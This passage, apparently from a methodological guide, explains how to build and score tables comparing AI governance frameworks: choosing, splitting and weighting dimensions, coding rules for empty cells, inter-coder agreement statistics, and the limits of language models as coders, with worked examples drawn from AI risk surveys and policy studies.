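Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, avoided this by scoring incidents instead of frameworks. They took nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and NIST's voluntary framework, and looked for signs of each in 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires once a high-risk system is on the market. In 57.5%, somebody had recalled, suspended or removed the system,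 mostly in reaction to events. A comparison of legal texts would show both duties as fully covered and miss this difference.

The results can't show which harms lack a duty, because Mumtaz and colleagues partly used the duties to choose which incidents to keep in the sample. They removed malicious misuse and pure misinformation, and then scams, impersonation and copyright disputes. That makes sense if the question is whether companies monitor their own systems, but it excludes the largest group of recorded harms, so the remaining 480 cases can't show whether anyone has a duty to prevent AI fraud.

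The paper's term "non-compliant" can also mislead, because the sample starts in 2020, four years before the AI Act existed, and the Act's high-risk rules still don't apply. The coding relied heavily on keywords in incident reports, so a missing keyword may only mean that a journalist didn't ask about monitoring. The paper's most striking figure is that 99.6% of incidents lack evidence of a data protection impact assessment, but the GDPR article that requires such assessments isn't in its table of the nine provisions.

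### Expert judgement

Experts can consider harms that haven't happened yet or that newspapers rarely report. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see everyone's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

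Participants assessed only the risks within their expertise, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors are to the risk, and how responsible each actor is for addressing it. Separately, all participants picked the three risks that concerned them most.

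A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Participants on average gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing one by 2030 if things carry on as they are. The average estimates were 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for power centralisation, and 16.6% for competition between developers. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With pragmatic efforts, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Participants judged users and the affected public the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

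These probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The rankings are also fragile, because the five risks with the highest average severity nearly tied, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The panel's order of priority also depends on the measure, since overreliance on AI came 20th by severity but 8th among the risks that most concerned the experts.

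The main limit for anyone choosing dimensions is that participants rated a ready-made list of risks, the MIT Repository's 24 subdomains, so their ratings can't reveal risks missing from it. A first round that asked them to name risks in their own words could have revealed such omissions.

AI welfare shows how a gap can persist from one study to the next. Only two of the Repository's 74 documents include the topic. Saeri and colleagues asked about it in the Delphi study, but none of the ten areas of harm on their scale was harm to AI systems, so they told participants to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Many found this hard, and the team left the ratings out of its main results, warning readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the topic is unimportant.

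The survey can help an author decide which thinly covered rows to look at first. Power centralisation and environmental harm are among the five risks that stayed above 10% even with pragmatic efforts, and also among the five subdomains covered by the fewest AGORA documents. That overlap is a good reason to check competition and environmental law before calling either topic a gap. Whether to also use expert ratings as weights in a total score is a separate choice.

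### A procedure for choosing dimensions

Since every source of dimensions has a blind spot, the practical answer is to use two and show the effect of each.

1. State where the list came from, including the version. The AI Incident Database still describes the MIT list as having 23 categories, so two authors who both say they used it may have different rows.
2. Fix the list and write a definition for every row before scoring anything. Add a "none of these" row for material that doesn't fit. A dimension added halfway through, like a changed inclusion rule, has to apply to every framework and go on record.
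3. Add dimensions from a second source that is likely to have different blind spots. Incident reports go well with a pooled list, because they may contain harms that no framework writer foresaw. The Delphi ratings would add nothing here to the MIT list, since the rows are the same.
4. Report the results for the original list and the extended one separately, and name the rows that account for any difference. If the second source adds no new rows, that is worth reporting too.

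Suppose an author compares twelve frameworks on a pooled list of 20 dimensions. Union coverage is 100%, and the average framework covers seven dimensions, or 35%. The author then reads a set of incident reports and finds five harms that aren't on the list. Two appear in a few frameworks and three in none. When the author adds all five to the list, union coverage falls to 22 of 25 dimensions, or 88%. If the frameworks cover an average of 0.5 of the new dimensions, average coverage falls to 7.5 of 25, or 30%.

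The finding that coverage is scattered hardly changes, but the finding that some dimensions have no coverage depends entirely on three rows missing from the first list. The author should print those rows with their definitions and the incidents behind them, so that readers who know of a rule covering one of the rows can point it out.

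## Splitting, merging and weighting dimensions: a worked example

Two authors who agree on which topics matter can still find different numbers of gaps, because one gives safety testing a single row in the table and the other gives it four. The example below shows this with three invented frameworks and six dimensions. A "yes" means that the framework deals with the topic at all.

| Dimension | A | B | C |
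|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | yes | yes | no |
| Safety testing | yes | no | yes |
| Human oversight | yes | yes | no |
| Data governance | yes | yes | no |
| Labour effects | no | no | no |
| Incident reporting | no | no | yes |

Framework A covers four of the six dimensions, B covers three and C covers two, so nine of the eighteen cells contain a yes and average coverage is 50%. Together they cover every dimension except labour effects, so union coverage is five out of six, or 83%.

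### Dividing one row or joining two

One author finds "safety testing" too vague and splits it into four rows: testing before release, testing after release, testing by outsiders, and testing of how several AI agents behave together. A requires tests before and after release. C requires tests before release and access for outside testers. No framework mentions multi-agent tests. The table now has nine rows and 27 cells, of which 11 contain a yes.

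Another author keeps testing as a single dimension but merges data governance and labour effects into "effects on people", since both concern how AI affects individuals. A and B have rules on data, so each gets a yes in the merged row.

| Version of the rows | Cells with a yes | Average coverage | Union coverage | Absent dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original six | 9 of 18 | 50% | 83% | Labour effects |
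| Testing split into four | 11 of 27 | 41% | 78% | Labour effects, multi-agent testing |
| Data and labour merged | 9 of 15 | 60% | 100% | None |

The frameworks' texts are the same in all three versions. An author can make the field look full of gaps by splitting rows, or nearly complete by merging them, with every cell still accurate.

If dealing with any part of a topic counts as covering it, splitting a row can never reduce the number of absent dimensions, and merging rows can never increase it. Union coverage, however, can rise or fall when a row is split. If the author split transparency into four rows, all of which A covers, union coverage would rise from 83% to 89% although nobody had found a new rule. If the author instead split labour effects into job losses, working conditions and surveillance of staff, three of eight dimensions would be absent and union coverage would fall to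 63%. Those three absent dimensions would be the same gap under three names, so authors should name the absent dimensions as well as count them.

Merged rows need a rule for what counts as a yes. Framework A gets a yes for "effects on people" only because it has rules on data. If a framework had to cover every part of a merged row, none would get a yes, and the table would show "effects on people" as absent even though two of the three frameworks have rules on data. Both results are misleading, which suggests that the row is too broad.

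One way to decide whether to split a dimension is to ask whether an organisation could do everything required under one part and ignore the other. A company can keep excellent records of its training data while replacing half its staff without notice, so data governance and labour effects need separate rows. Testing before release and testing after it need separate rows for the same reason. Any duty can be divided further, for example into testing in English and testing in other languages, so where to stop depends on the question the table is meant to answer. A regulator of companies whose AI agents trade with one another needs the multi-agent row, but a hospital buying one system to read X-rays probably doesn't.

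### A new proposal, and how much each row counts

A fourth framework, proposal D, covers testing, labour effects and incident reporting. If D compares the frameworks on only those three topics, it scores 3 of 3, C scores 2, A scores 1 and B scores 0. On the full list of six, D scores 3, level with B and behind A. Both sets of scores are correct. D's real contribution is its coverage of labour effects, which the other three frameworks omit. Including D therefore raises union coverage, the share of topics covered by at least one framework, from 83% to 100%.

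A defender of D may reply that labour effects should count for more than, say, transparency because they matter more. We can represent this by giving each dimension j a weight w(j). A framework's weighted coverage is then the sum of the weights of the dimensions it covers, divided by the sum of all the weights. If every weight is 1, this equals ordinary coverage.

If labour effects get a weight of w and the other five dimensions keep a weight of 1, A scores 4/(5 + w) and D scores (2 + w)/(5 + w). They tie when w is 2, meaning labour effects count twice as much as each other dimension. A comes first below that weight and D comes first above it. People could reasonably disagree about whether the weight should be above or below 2.

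A table without stated weights gives every row equal weight. When the first author split testing into four rows, testing's share of the total weight rose from one-sixth to four-ninths. Splitting labour effects into three rows, all of which D covers, would produce the same scores as giving it a weight of 3, with D at 5 of 8 and A at 4 of 8. Readers are likely to question a weight of 3 but less likely to question three rows, because the extra rows look thorough.

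### Why a complete list doesn't help

An author cannot avoid these choices by including every possible dimension in order to favour no one. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe published a theorem that shows why, which he called the theorem of the ugly duckling. As Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the name comes from the consequence that if likeness depends on the number of shared properties, and every possible property counts, an ugly duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans.

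A yes/no property divides n distinct objects into those that have it and those that don't, so each property can be treated as the set of objects that have it. There are 2^n possible sets. Two objects share a property when both are in its set. Each of the other n − 2 objects can be in the set or out of it, so every pair shares the same number of properties, 2^(n−2).

For A, B and C, n is 3, so a row can have eight patterns of yes and no. A and B both have a yes in two of them, one where C also has a yes and one where it doesn't. The other two pairs also have two patterns each. Adding D gives 16 patterns, and any two frameworks both have a yes in four of them.

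In the invented table, however, A and B share three topics, A and C share one, and B and C share none. A and B look alike because transparency, human oversight and data governance all have a yes for A and B only, while no topic has a yes for B and C only. If each of the eight possible yes/no patterns appeared once, every pair would look equally similar.

One could object that transparency and human oversight are different topics even if the same frameworks cover both, so they should count as two shared properties. Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, makes the same count as Watanabe and concedes that it treats properties only as classes of things. But he thought counting properties by their meaning was unpromising, because it is so hard to say where one property ends and another begins. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether safety testing should be one row or four.

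In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) later grouped the ugly duckling with Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Watanabe saw both puzzles as cases of a relativity that comes from logic and language, and in a table of frameworks the language is the list of row headings.

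Blumson thinks the conclusion that everything is equally alike is absurd, since it would make a raven resemble a writing desk as much as it resembles a magpie. Blumson would still count shared properties, but weight them by how natural or important they are. Goodman had already considered weighting by importance and called it "a highly volatile matter". Which bags at an airport check-in desk are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A spectator may notice their shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about where the bags are going.

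Goodman's objection is less damaging for comparisons of AI frameworks because a table can be made for one stated reader with one stated question, which settles what is important well enough to choose weights. Without such a reader, it is safer to name the property that two frameworks share and not call them similar, since Goodman also argues that calling two things similar adds nothing once the shared property has been named. For example, a reader can check that A and B both have rules on data governance, but whether A resembles B more than it resembles C depends on which rows are in the table.

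### Five reviews of the same kind of material

Several papers have sorted AI ethics guidelines under their own headings, and their results show the effects of splitting and merging. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) reduces 47 principles from six prominent documents to five. All six documents are also among the 84 that *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) sorts under eleven principles. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compares 21 guidelines on 22 issues, and its 2020 version covers 22 guidelines. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) groups 47 principles (the same number by coincidence) under eight themes. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) arrives at 17 principles.

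| Review | Documents | Headings | Privacy | Accountability | Effects on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Cowls | 6 | 5 | Part of avoiding harm | Merged with intelligibility | No heading |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 | Own heading | Own heading | No heading |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 | Own heading | Part of responsibility | No heading |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 | Own heading | Merged with liability | Own heading |
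| Hagendorff | 21 | 22 | Own heading | Own heading | Own heading |

Nearly two-thirds of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed date from 2017 to 2019, and almost all are non-binding. These counts reflect what organisations wrote during a burst of interest in AI ethics and are a poor guide to the rules that apply today, but the sorting problem hasn't changed.

Reviewing more documents doesn't necessarily produce more headings, since Hagendorff found more issues in 21 guidelines than Jobin and colleagues found principles in 84. The breadth of the headings also affects how much agreement a review finds. Floridi and Cowls called the overlap between their six documents "impressive and reassuring". They found a privacy principle in five of the six, but they put privacy under non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm. All six documents warn against some kind of harm, so the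 one without a privacy principle still counts as covering non-maleficence. If privacy had its own row, that document would have an empty cell there.

Floridi and Cowls warn that similar terms often mean different things in different documents. Jobin and colleagues sorted many more documents under narrower headings and found no principle that appears in all 84. Five principles appear in more than half, but their interpretation and the advice on putting them into practice vary from document to document.

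Sometimes merging two rows removes an apparent disagreement between reviews. Jobin and colleagues count explainability as part of transparency and find the combined principle in 73 of 84 documents (87%). Hagendorff gives the two topics separate rows, with transparency in 15 of 21 guidelines (71%) and explainability in 10 (48%). Three of the guidelines that discuss explainability have no entry for transparency, so a merged row would include 18 of the 21 (86%). The match is partly luck, because the reviews used different documents and Hagendorff generally required at least a paragraph of discussion, but most of the apparent difference comes from splitting the row.

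Labour effects show how a comparison can lose a topic that has no dimension of its own. Hagendorff's table has a row for the future of employment, with entries for 8 of 21 guidelines. Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents include a Finnish ministry's report on work in the age of AI and a set of principles from UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, but none of the eleven principles in their comparison is about work. The nearest is solidarity, which includes social security and appears in only six documents. A reader of that list couldn't tell that some guidelines cover labour or that most omit it.

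Unusually, Corrêa and colleagues state their rule for creating headings. A principle got its own heading only if it appeared more than ten times and they couldn't place it in another category without rewriting that category's description. This prevents needless splitting, but a rare topic can't have its own heading, however distinct it is. Their method also shows that the number of headings is a poor guide to what a list covers. They began with 17 principles from earlier reviews and ended with 17, but not the same ones. They merged diversity, inclusion and accessibility, moved auditability under transparency, removed the heading for solidarity, and added headings for labour rights, children's rights, education and truthfulness.

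How a heading is defined can also determine whether a topic counts as absent. Hagendorff describes some omissions in the text rather than in table rows, and reports that none of the guidelines discusses the danger of a malevolent artificial general intelligence or threats to human existence. Yet the Asilomar AI Principles, which are among the 21 guidelines, warn about AI that recursively improves itself, as Floridi and Cowls mention. A row on "loss of control over advanced AI" might therefore have had an entry, while a row on "malevolent AI" would have been empty.

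### Weights inside a formula

Weights are harder to spot when a study turns its table into a single score. Hung and colleagues did this in September 2026 for 684 US federal documents from AGORA, and compared them with the Delphi ratings of how vulnerable 14 economic sectors are to 24 AI risks. The documents include both proposals and enacted law, and their last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

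The study measures coverage in two ways. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a topic. Depth is the share of those documents that treat it well, which for a risk usually means at least a paragraph setting out specific measures. A risk can score high on one and low on the other. Almost half of the documents mention security weaknesses in AI systems or attacks on them, but only 22% of those treat the topic well. Only 38 documents mention toxic content, but 45% of them treat it well, and no risk has a depth above 50%.

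Hung and colleagues then calculate how far the attention each sector receives falls short of its vulnerability:

1. Convert the experts' rating of the sector's vulnerability to each risk, from 1 to 5, into a number v between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4.
2. Find s, the share of the documents mentioning that risk that also mention the sector.
3. Subtract s from v. A positive result means that the sector gets less attention than its rating would suggest.
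4. Square the results for all 24 risks, take their average, and take the square root. This is the sector's attention score.

For fraud in finance and insurance, the rating is 5, so v is 1. Only 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention the sector, so the difference is 0.80.

Another version of the score includes depth by replacing s with √(s × D′), the geometric mean of the sector's share and an adjusted depth. D′ equals 0.1 + 0.9D, where D is the share of documents that treat the pair well, among those that mention both the risk and the sector. The 0.1 keeps coverage above zero when documents mention a pair only briefly. If D for fraud in finance were 40% (an invented figure), D′ would be 0.46, coverage would be √(0.20 × 0.46), or about 0.30, and the difference would be 0.70. If D were zero, coverage would be about 0.14 and the difference 0.86.

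Each step involves a judgement about what should count. Squaring gives large differences more weight. Two sectors can have the same average difference across two risks, but one with differences of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.50, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.64. Squaring also removes the minus sign, so a sector that gets more attention than its rating suggests can score the same as one that gets less. This matters little for finance, because its ratings are far above its coverage, but it makes middling scores harder to interpret.

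The list of risks also adds hidden weights. All 24 risks count equally, but the MIT taxonomy they come from divides some of its seven domains more finely than others. Privacy and security has two risks, so it gets a twelfth of the weight, while AI safety and failures has six and gets a quarter. AI safety and failures therefore counts three times as much as privacy and security, although nobody decided that it should.

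The same thing happens with columns. Hung and colleagues point out that a narrow document and a major executive action each count once. A large law that AGORA's staff have split into sections counts several times.

Finance and insurance has the largest attention score. Experts gave it a median rating of 5 on 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on any domain of risk mention it. With depth included, finance and health care have the largest scores. The order of the other sectors changes, and the information sector and national security look worse than on breadth alone. Hung and colleagues warn that ratings and document shares are different kinds of quantity, so the scores can rank sectors but can't measure the size of a gap. Most differences are positive by construction, since ratings tend to be fairly high and hardly any sector appears in every document on a risk.

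None of the 684 documents mentions AI welfare, so step 2 would divide zero by zero for this risk. The study instead treats coverage as zero, which makes each sector's full vulnerability rating count as a shortfall. When Hung and colleagues dropped this risk and recalculated the scores, little changed. On attention, finance still had the largest score, and information swapped places with the adjacent trade, transport and utilities sector. With depth included, information swapped with national security, and the order of the bottom sectors changed slightly.

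That is reassuring, but the test was fairly easy. Experts rated most sectors between 1 and 3 for vulnerability to problems of AI welfare, so the row added little to any score. The study's other check, lowering the floor from 0.1 to 0.05, had more effect. Health care and national security swapped places, which took health care out of the top two, while finance kept its position. So the result for finance looks solid, but health care's exact rank depends on a constant the researchers picked. Neither check changed how the list divides up the risks.

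Dropping AI welfare barely changes the ranking of sectors, but it reverses the finding that a risk is absent from the documents. AI welfare is the only one of the 24 risks that no document mentions, so union coverage is 23 of 24, or 96%. Without that row, coverage is 100%. An author therefore has to test each claim separately.

### Four tests for a table

The first thing to try is splitting the broadest rows by a rule stated in advance, such as the stage of a system's life or who owes the duty, and noting which new rows are empty. In the invented table, labour effects are absent both before and after testing is split, while the gap in multi-agent testing appears only after the split. Both gaps are worth reporting, but readers need to know that the multi-agent gap is within testing, a topic that A and C cover.

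Merging rows can remove a gap. Of the fifteen ways to merge two of the six original rows, only the five that combine labour effects with another topic remove the labour gap, so the gap doesn't depend on how the author groups the other topics. An author could keep merging until one row remained, so the merges most worth trying are ones that somebody has used before. For the federal documents, the MIT taxonomy's own seven domains are an obvious choice. AI welfare shares a domain with lack of robustness, which 261 documents mention, so AI welfare no longer appears as a gap at that level. The author then has to argue that it deserves its own row, for instance because a rule on robustness doesn't address AI welfare.

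Dropping one row at a time takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. Average coverage by A, B and C is 50% with all six rows. It falls to 47% without any one of transparency, testing, oversight or data governance, and rises to 53% without incident reporting and 60% without labour effects, so "about half" is a fair description. Union coverage is 100% without labour effects and 80% without any one of the other rows. Any claim that something is missing therefore depends on the labour effects row, which needs the most careful definition.

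The author can test the weighting by doubling each row's weight in turn and checking whether the order of the frameworks changes. Doubling either labour effects or incident reporting brings D level with A, at four-sevenths each, so ranking A above D requires an argument about which topics matter most. A stays ahead of B under any set of positive weights, because it covers everything that B covers and safety testing as well.

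## Filling the cells: scoring rules, agreement between coders, and AI models as coders

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It exempts systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Anyone comparing frameworks would put this clause in the row for notice to users, but its score depends on the scale, and two careful coders using the same scale may still score it differently.

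### One clause on three scales

The simplest mark is a tick. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools & Features Comparison* uses ticks to show which of six features, such as assessment questions or technical code, each of 18 governance tools has. Ticks work well here because a tool either has a feature or doesn't. They are less useful for topics, because Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which requires notice to users, would get the same tick as a declaration that merely calls openness important.

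In their study of US federal documents, Hung and colleagues used three marks. "None" means the document doesn't mention the risk. "Minimal" means a brief mention, no longer than a few sentences, without specific measures. "Good" means comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more. Article 50(1) fits none of these descriptions. At two sentences, it is short enough for "minimal", but it contains a specific duty, which "minimal" excludes.

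*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post that scores 21 frameworks, separates mention, provision and enforcement on a scale from 0 to 3. A topic that appears only in a preamble or a list of principles gets 1. Specific requirements or recommended practices get 2, or 3 if they are backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body. Article 50(1) on its own gets 2, but Article 99 of the Act sets fines for breaching it of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so a coder who has also read Article 99 will give it 3.

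| Scale | Mark for notice to users | Rule that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Tick | Yes | None needed |
| None, minimal, good | Minimal or good | Whether content outweighs length |
| 0 to 3 | 2 or 3 | Whether to read the penalties elsewhere in the law |

The wording of the row also affects the score. Under a scoring note in Hung and colleagues' rubric, coders count a risk as covered only if the document addresses the risk itself. One of their risks is overreliance, which includes treating AI systems as if they were human. Article 50(1) helps with that but never mentions the risk, so a strict coder would choose "none". The Act's preamble does mention the dangers of impersonation and deception, so coders also need to know whether a preamble counts.

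Another problem with the 0–3 scale is that it combines how specific a rule is with whether anyone enforces it. A company policy with forty pages of test procedures and a guideline with one recommended practice both get a 2, while a one-line legal duty with a fine attached gets a 3. The AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems would also get a 3. Scoring only the content, with separate columns for legal force and starting date, is a better way to find out whether rules are scattered or missing.

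### What has to stand behind each mark

Every mark needs a quotation and its location (the article, paragraph or page) in a dated version of the document. For Article 50(1), the quotation could be "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". This slows the work down, but readers who disagree with a mark can then dispute how a specific sentence was read. The forum post includes the excerpts behind its scores, and its author invites challenges.

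*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) shows what can go wrong when coders don't record how they produced their labels. The paper tests a tool that audits studies of climate policy. An earlier version of the paper compared the tool with labels that two people had produced with help from a language model, without recording how. For the new version, two outside annotators labelled 55 cells as low, medium or high risk without AI, then resolved their disagreements. The old labels matched the new ones in only 31 cells, fewer than the 46 that would have matched if every cell had been marked "medium".

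An empty cell has nothing to quote, so it needs a code that explains why it is empty:

- Silent: the coder read the whole document, which could have dealt with the topic but doesn't.
- Out of scope: the document's own terms exclude the topic. A law on the energy use of data centres isn't deficient because it has no rules on hiring.
- Not found: the coder looked, but a missing annex, an unfamiliar language or a search limited to keywords leaves room for doubt.

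Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, where they built a model that checks an AI agent's output against many rules at once. They used the single label "N/A" both for rules that don't apply and for rules that apply but can't be assessed from the record. They point out that an operator can ignore the first kind but may need to investigate the second, and they suggest checking a rule's precondition as a separate question. In a table of frameworks, that means asking whether a topic is within a document's scope before asking what the document does about it.

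The codes used for empty cells change a framework's coverage score. Suppose a framework covers 6 of 20 dimensions, is silent on 7, excludes 4 from its scope and has 3 cells marked "not found". Treating all the empty cells alike gives coverage of 30%. Without the four that are out of scope, coverage is 6 of 16, or 38%, and it could be as high as 56% if the three "not found" dimensions turn out to be covered. The author should report the range from 38% to 56%. The scope has to come from the document's own text, since otherwise an author could raise a favourite framework's score by declaring its omissions out of scope.

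Large searches produce many "not found" cells. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and report that 32 of the 100 largest acknowledged no AI risks. The search of each company's website kept at most 80 results, and a language model then coded only passages that contained certain keywords, so under the codes above those 32 companies would be "not found" rather than "silent". To reduce this doubt, the researchers scanned the documents that the model had recommended excluding, reviewed every classification, and invited companies to send corrections or missing documents. Their emails reached 173 companies, and 16 responded.

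### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should code the same sample without seeing each other's marks. If they often disagree, the rules are too vague or the documents too ambiguous, and a third person's marks would be no more trustworthy. The percentage of cells on which they agree is a misleading measure when most cells are empty, because two people who hardly mark anything will agree on almost every cell.

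Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cells on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each made as many marks as before but placed them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

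In this invented example, two coders have each marked 100 cells.

| | Coder 2: covered | Coder 2: empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: covered | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Coder 1: empty | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

They agree on 90 cells, so p_o is 0.90. By chance, both would mark a cell as covered with probability 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049, and both would leave it empty with probability 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649. These add up to a p_e of about 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. If they had agreed on 45 covered cells and 45 empty ones, with the ten disagreements split evenly, agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80.

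Both coders would report average coverage of 7%, so comparing their totals would not reveal that they agree on only two of the 12 cells that at least one of them marked as covered. They could easily name different topics as absent. By a common convention, a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 counts as "fair" agreement, which seems generous here. Kappa can also drop sharply after a few slips when covered cells are rare, so it is best to publish the small table along with it.

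The climate policy annotators had a milder version of this problem. They agreed on 45 of the 54 cells that both rated (83%), but kappa was only 0.56 because most of the cells were "medium". Four of their 13 disagreements were about whether a dimension applied, and the kappa leaves those out. A table with an "out of scope" code needs an agreement figure for that code too.

On an ordered scale, a weighted kappa gives less weight to near misses than to larger disagreements. With quadratic weights and three marks, confusing "none" with "good" counts four times as much as confusing "none" with "minimal". All nine of the climate annotators' disagreements over ratings were by one step, and weighting raises their kappa from 0.56 to 0.62.

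Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders who have both marked every cell. Researchers use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more coders or when some have skipped cells, as happens when six people divide up the documents. Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the marks were pooled and reassigned at random. It also works with ordered scales. For the invented table above, alpha is 0.24, almost the same as kappa.

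### The MIT and CSET pilot

Scoring 1,000 documents on 24 risks means filling 24,000 cells, which is why researchers have turned to language models. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted this approach on the AGORA archive in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a joint project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET. They compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents from several US jurisdictions, assessing both agreement and cost. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents.

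Hung and colleagues, who based their federal study on these classifications, say the model performed best of the five tested. But neither their description of the pilot nor CSET's summary includes agreement figures, so the model could still be a poor coder.

Six documents are also too few to test rare topics. The model found mentions of multi-agent risks in 9 of the 684 federal documents. A random sample of six from the 684 would have about an 8% chance of including any of those 9. The pilot was therefore unlikely to show whether the model recognises the topic, and rare topics are the ones that appear as gaps in tables.

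CSET announced in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* on 9 April 2026 that the project had grown to over 1,000 documents. According to learnbydoingwithsteven's Substack summary of the same title, the researchers also replaced a five-point scale with the three-point one, which they considered more reliable, and revised the prompts to make the model less overconfident. Coders usually agree more when they have fewer options, partly because there are fewer ways to disagree. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* page reports that a systematic validation study is still under way, with spot checks in the meantime.

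A sister project did publish agreement figures. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten AI incidents, then discussed their ratings and agreed on consensus labels. Before the discussion, their weighted kappa was only 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act. Several of the eight models tested matched the consensus on severity better than the experts had matched each other. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because the consensus corrects individual mistakes that were still present when the experts' ratings were compared with each other.

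Four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on the AI Act's risk levels less than chance would predict. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 reached the human level on every classification. But this test used the same ten incidents that had exposed the errors, so the new prompt may suit only those ten. The researchers plan to keep a set of human-reviewed incidents for checking later versions.

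### The "governance failure" error

One of the 24 risks is "governance failure", meaning regulation and oversight that can't keep pace with AI. A law that creates an oversight board covers this risk only if it addresses the possibility that governance will fail. The model often missed this distinction. CSET's summary of the pilot listed governance failure first among the most covered risks. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's map listed it second, with a warning that the result was unusable.

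The scoring note in Hung and colleagues' rubric addresses this error. Under the note, general governance structures don't count as coverage of governance failure unless the document explicitly describes how they might fail or become ineffective. Even so, the study recorded more coverage of governance failure than one would expect if the note had worked. It found coverage in 267 of 684 documents, second only to security vulnerabilities with 332. Governance failure also received 107 "good" marks, the most for any risk and well ahead of the 73 for security vulnerabilities.

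Some of those marks are surely right, since members of Congress do write bills about gaps in oversight. But it would be surprising if 107 federal documents both described how AI governance might fail and set out detailed measures against it. According to the Substack summary, in April the model was still marking governance failure too often in response to broad terms such as "risk management". The current MIT AI Risk Repository page no longer includes the specific warning, only the general one about governance language, but it still ranks governance failure among the most covered risks.

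So there is no good evidence that the note corrected the error, and Hung and colleagues' finding that governance risks get a lot of federal attention is doubtful to the extent that it relies on this category. Two people could test it by reading thirty of the 107 documents and looking for the passage on how governance might fail, which would take an afternoon if a quotation were published for every mark.

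The same study's appendix also swaps two definitions, printing the one for fraud and scams under the heading for cyberattacks and weapons, and vice versa. This may be only a layout error, but if the model worked from the same text, some of the 160 documents counted under fraud may belong under cyberattacks. A second model given the same instructions could have made the same mistake, so agreement between the two would not rule it out.

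### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Suppose 10 of 100 documents discuss governance failure, and another 30 only use the language of governance. Two models that respond to the language will mark the same 40 documents. Their kappa is a perfect 1, even though three-quarters of their marks are wrong. A careful human coder who marks only the right 10 would agree with either model on 70 documents, for a kappa of 0.29.

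Different models are likely to share errors like this because they learn from much of the same text and get the same instructions in a coding project. The *Governance Genome Explorer*, which scores governance documents on hundreds of features, reports an alpha of 0.942 for its language model coders. That is good evidence the scores are stable, but a lawyer might still disagree with them. Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence that the scores are correct, because a model that misreads a category can misread it the same way every time. In the incident study, Opus 4.6 gave the same classification on repeated runs 94% of the time.

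Models and people can also disagree widely. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two researchers rated 280 papers for relevance and had a kappa of 0.31 with each other. One had a kappa of −0.008 with ChatGPT, and the other had 0.172 with Claude. Relevance is partly subjective, so models and people may well disagree less about, for example, whether a clause contains a duty.

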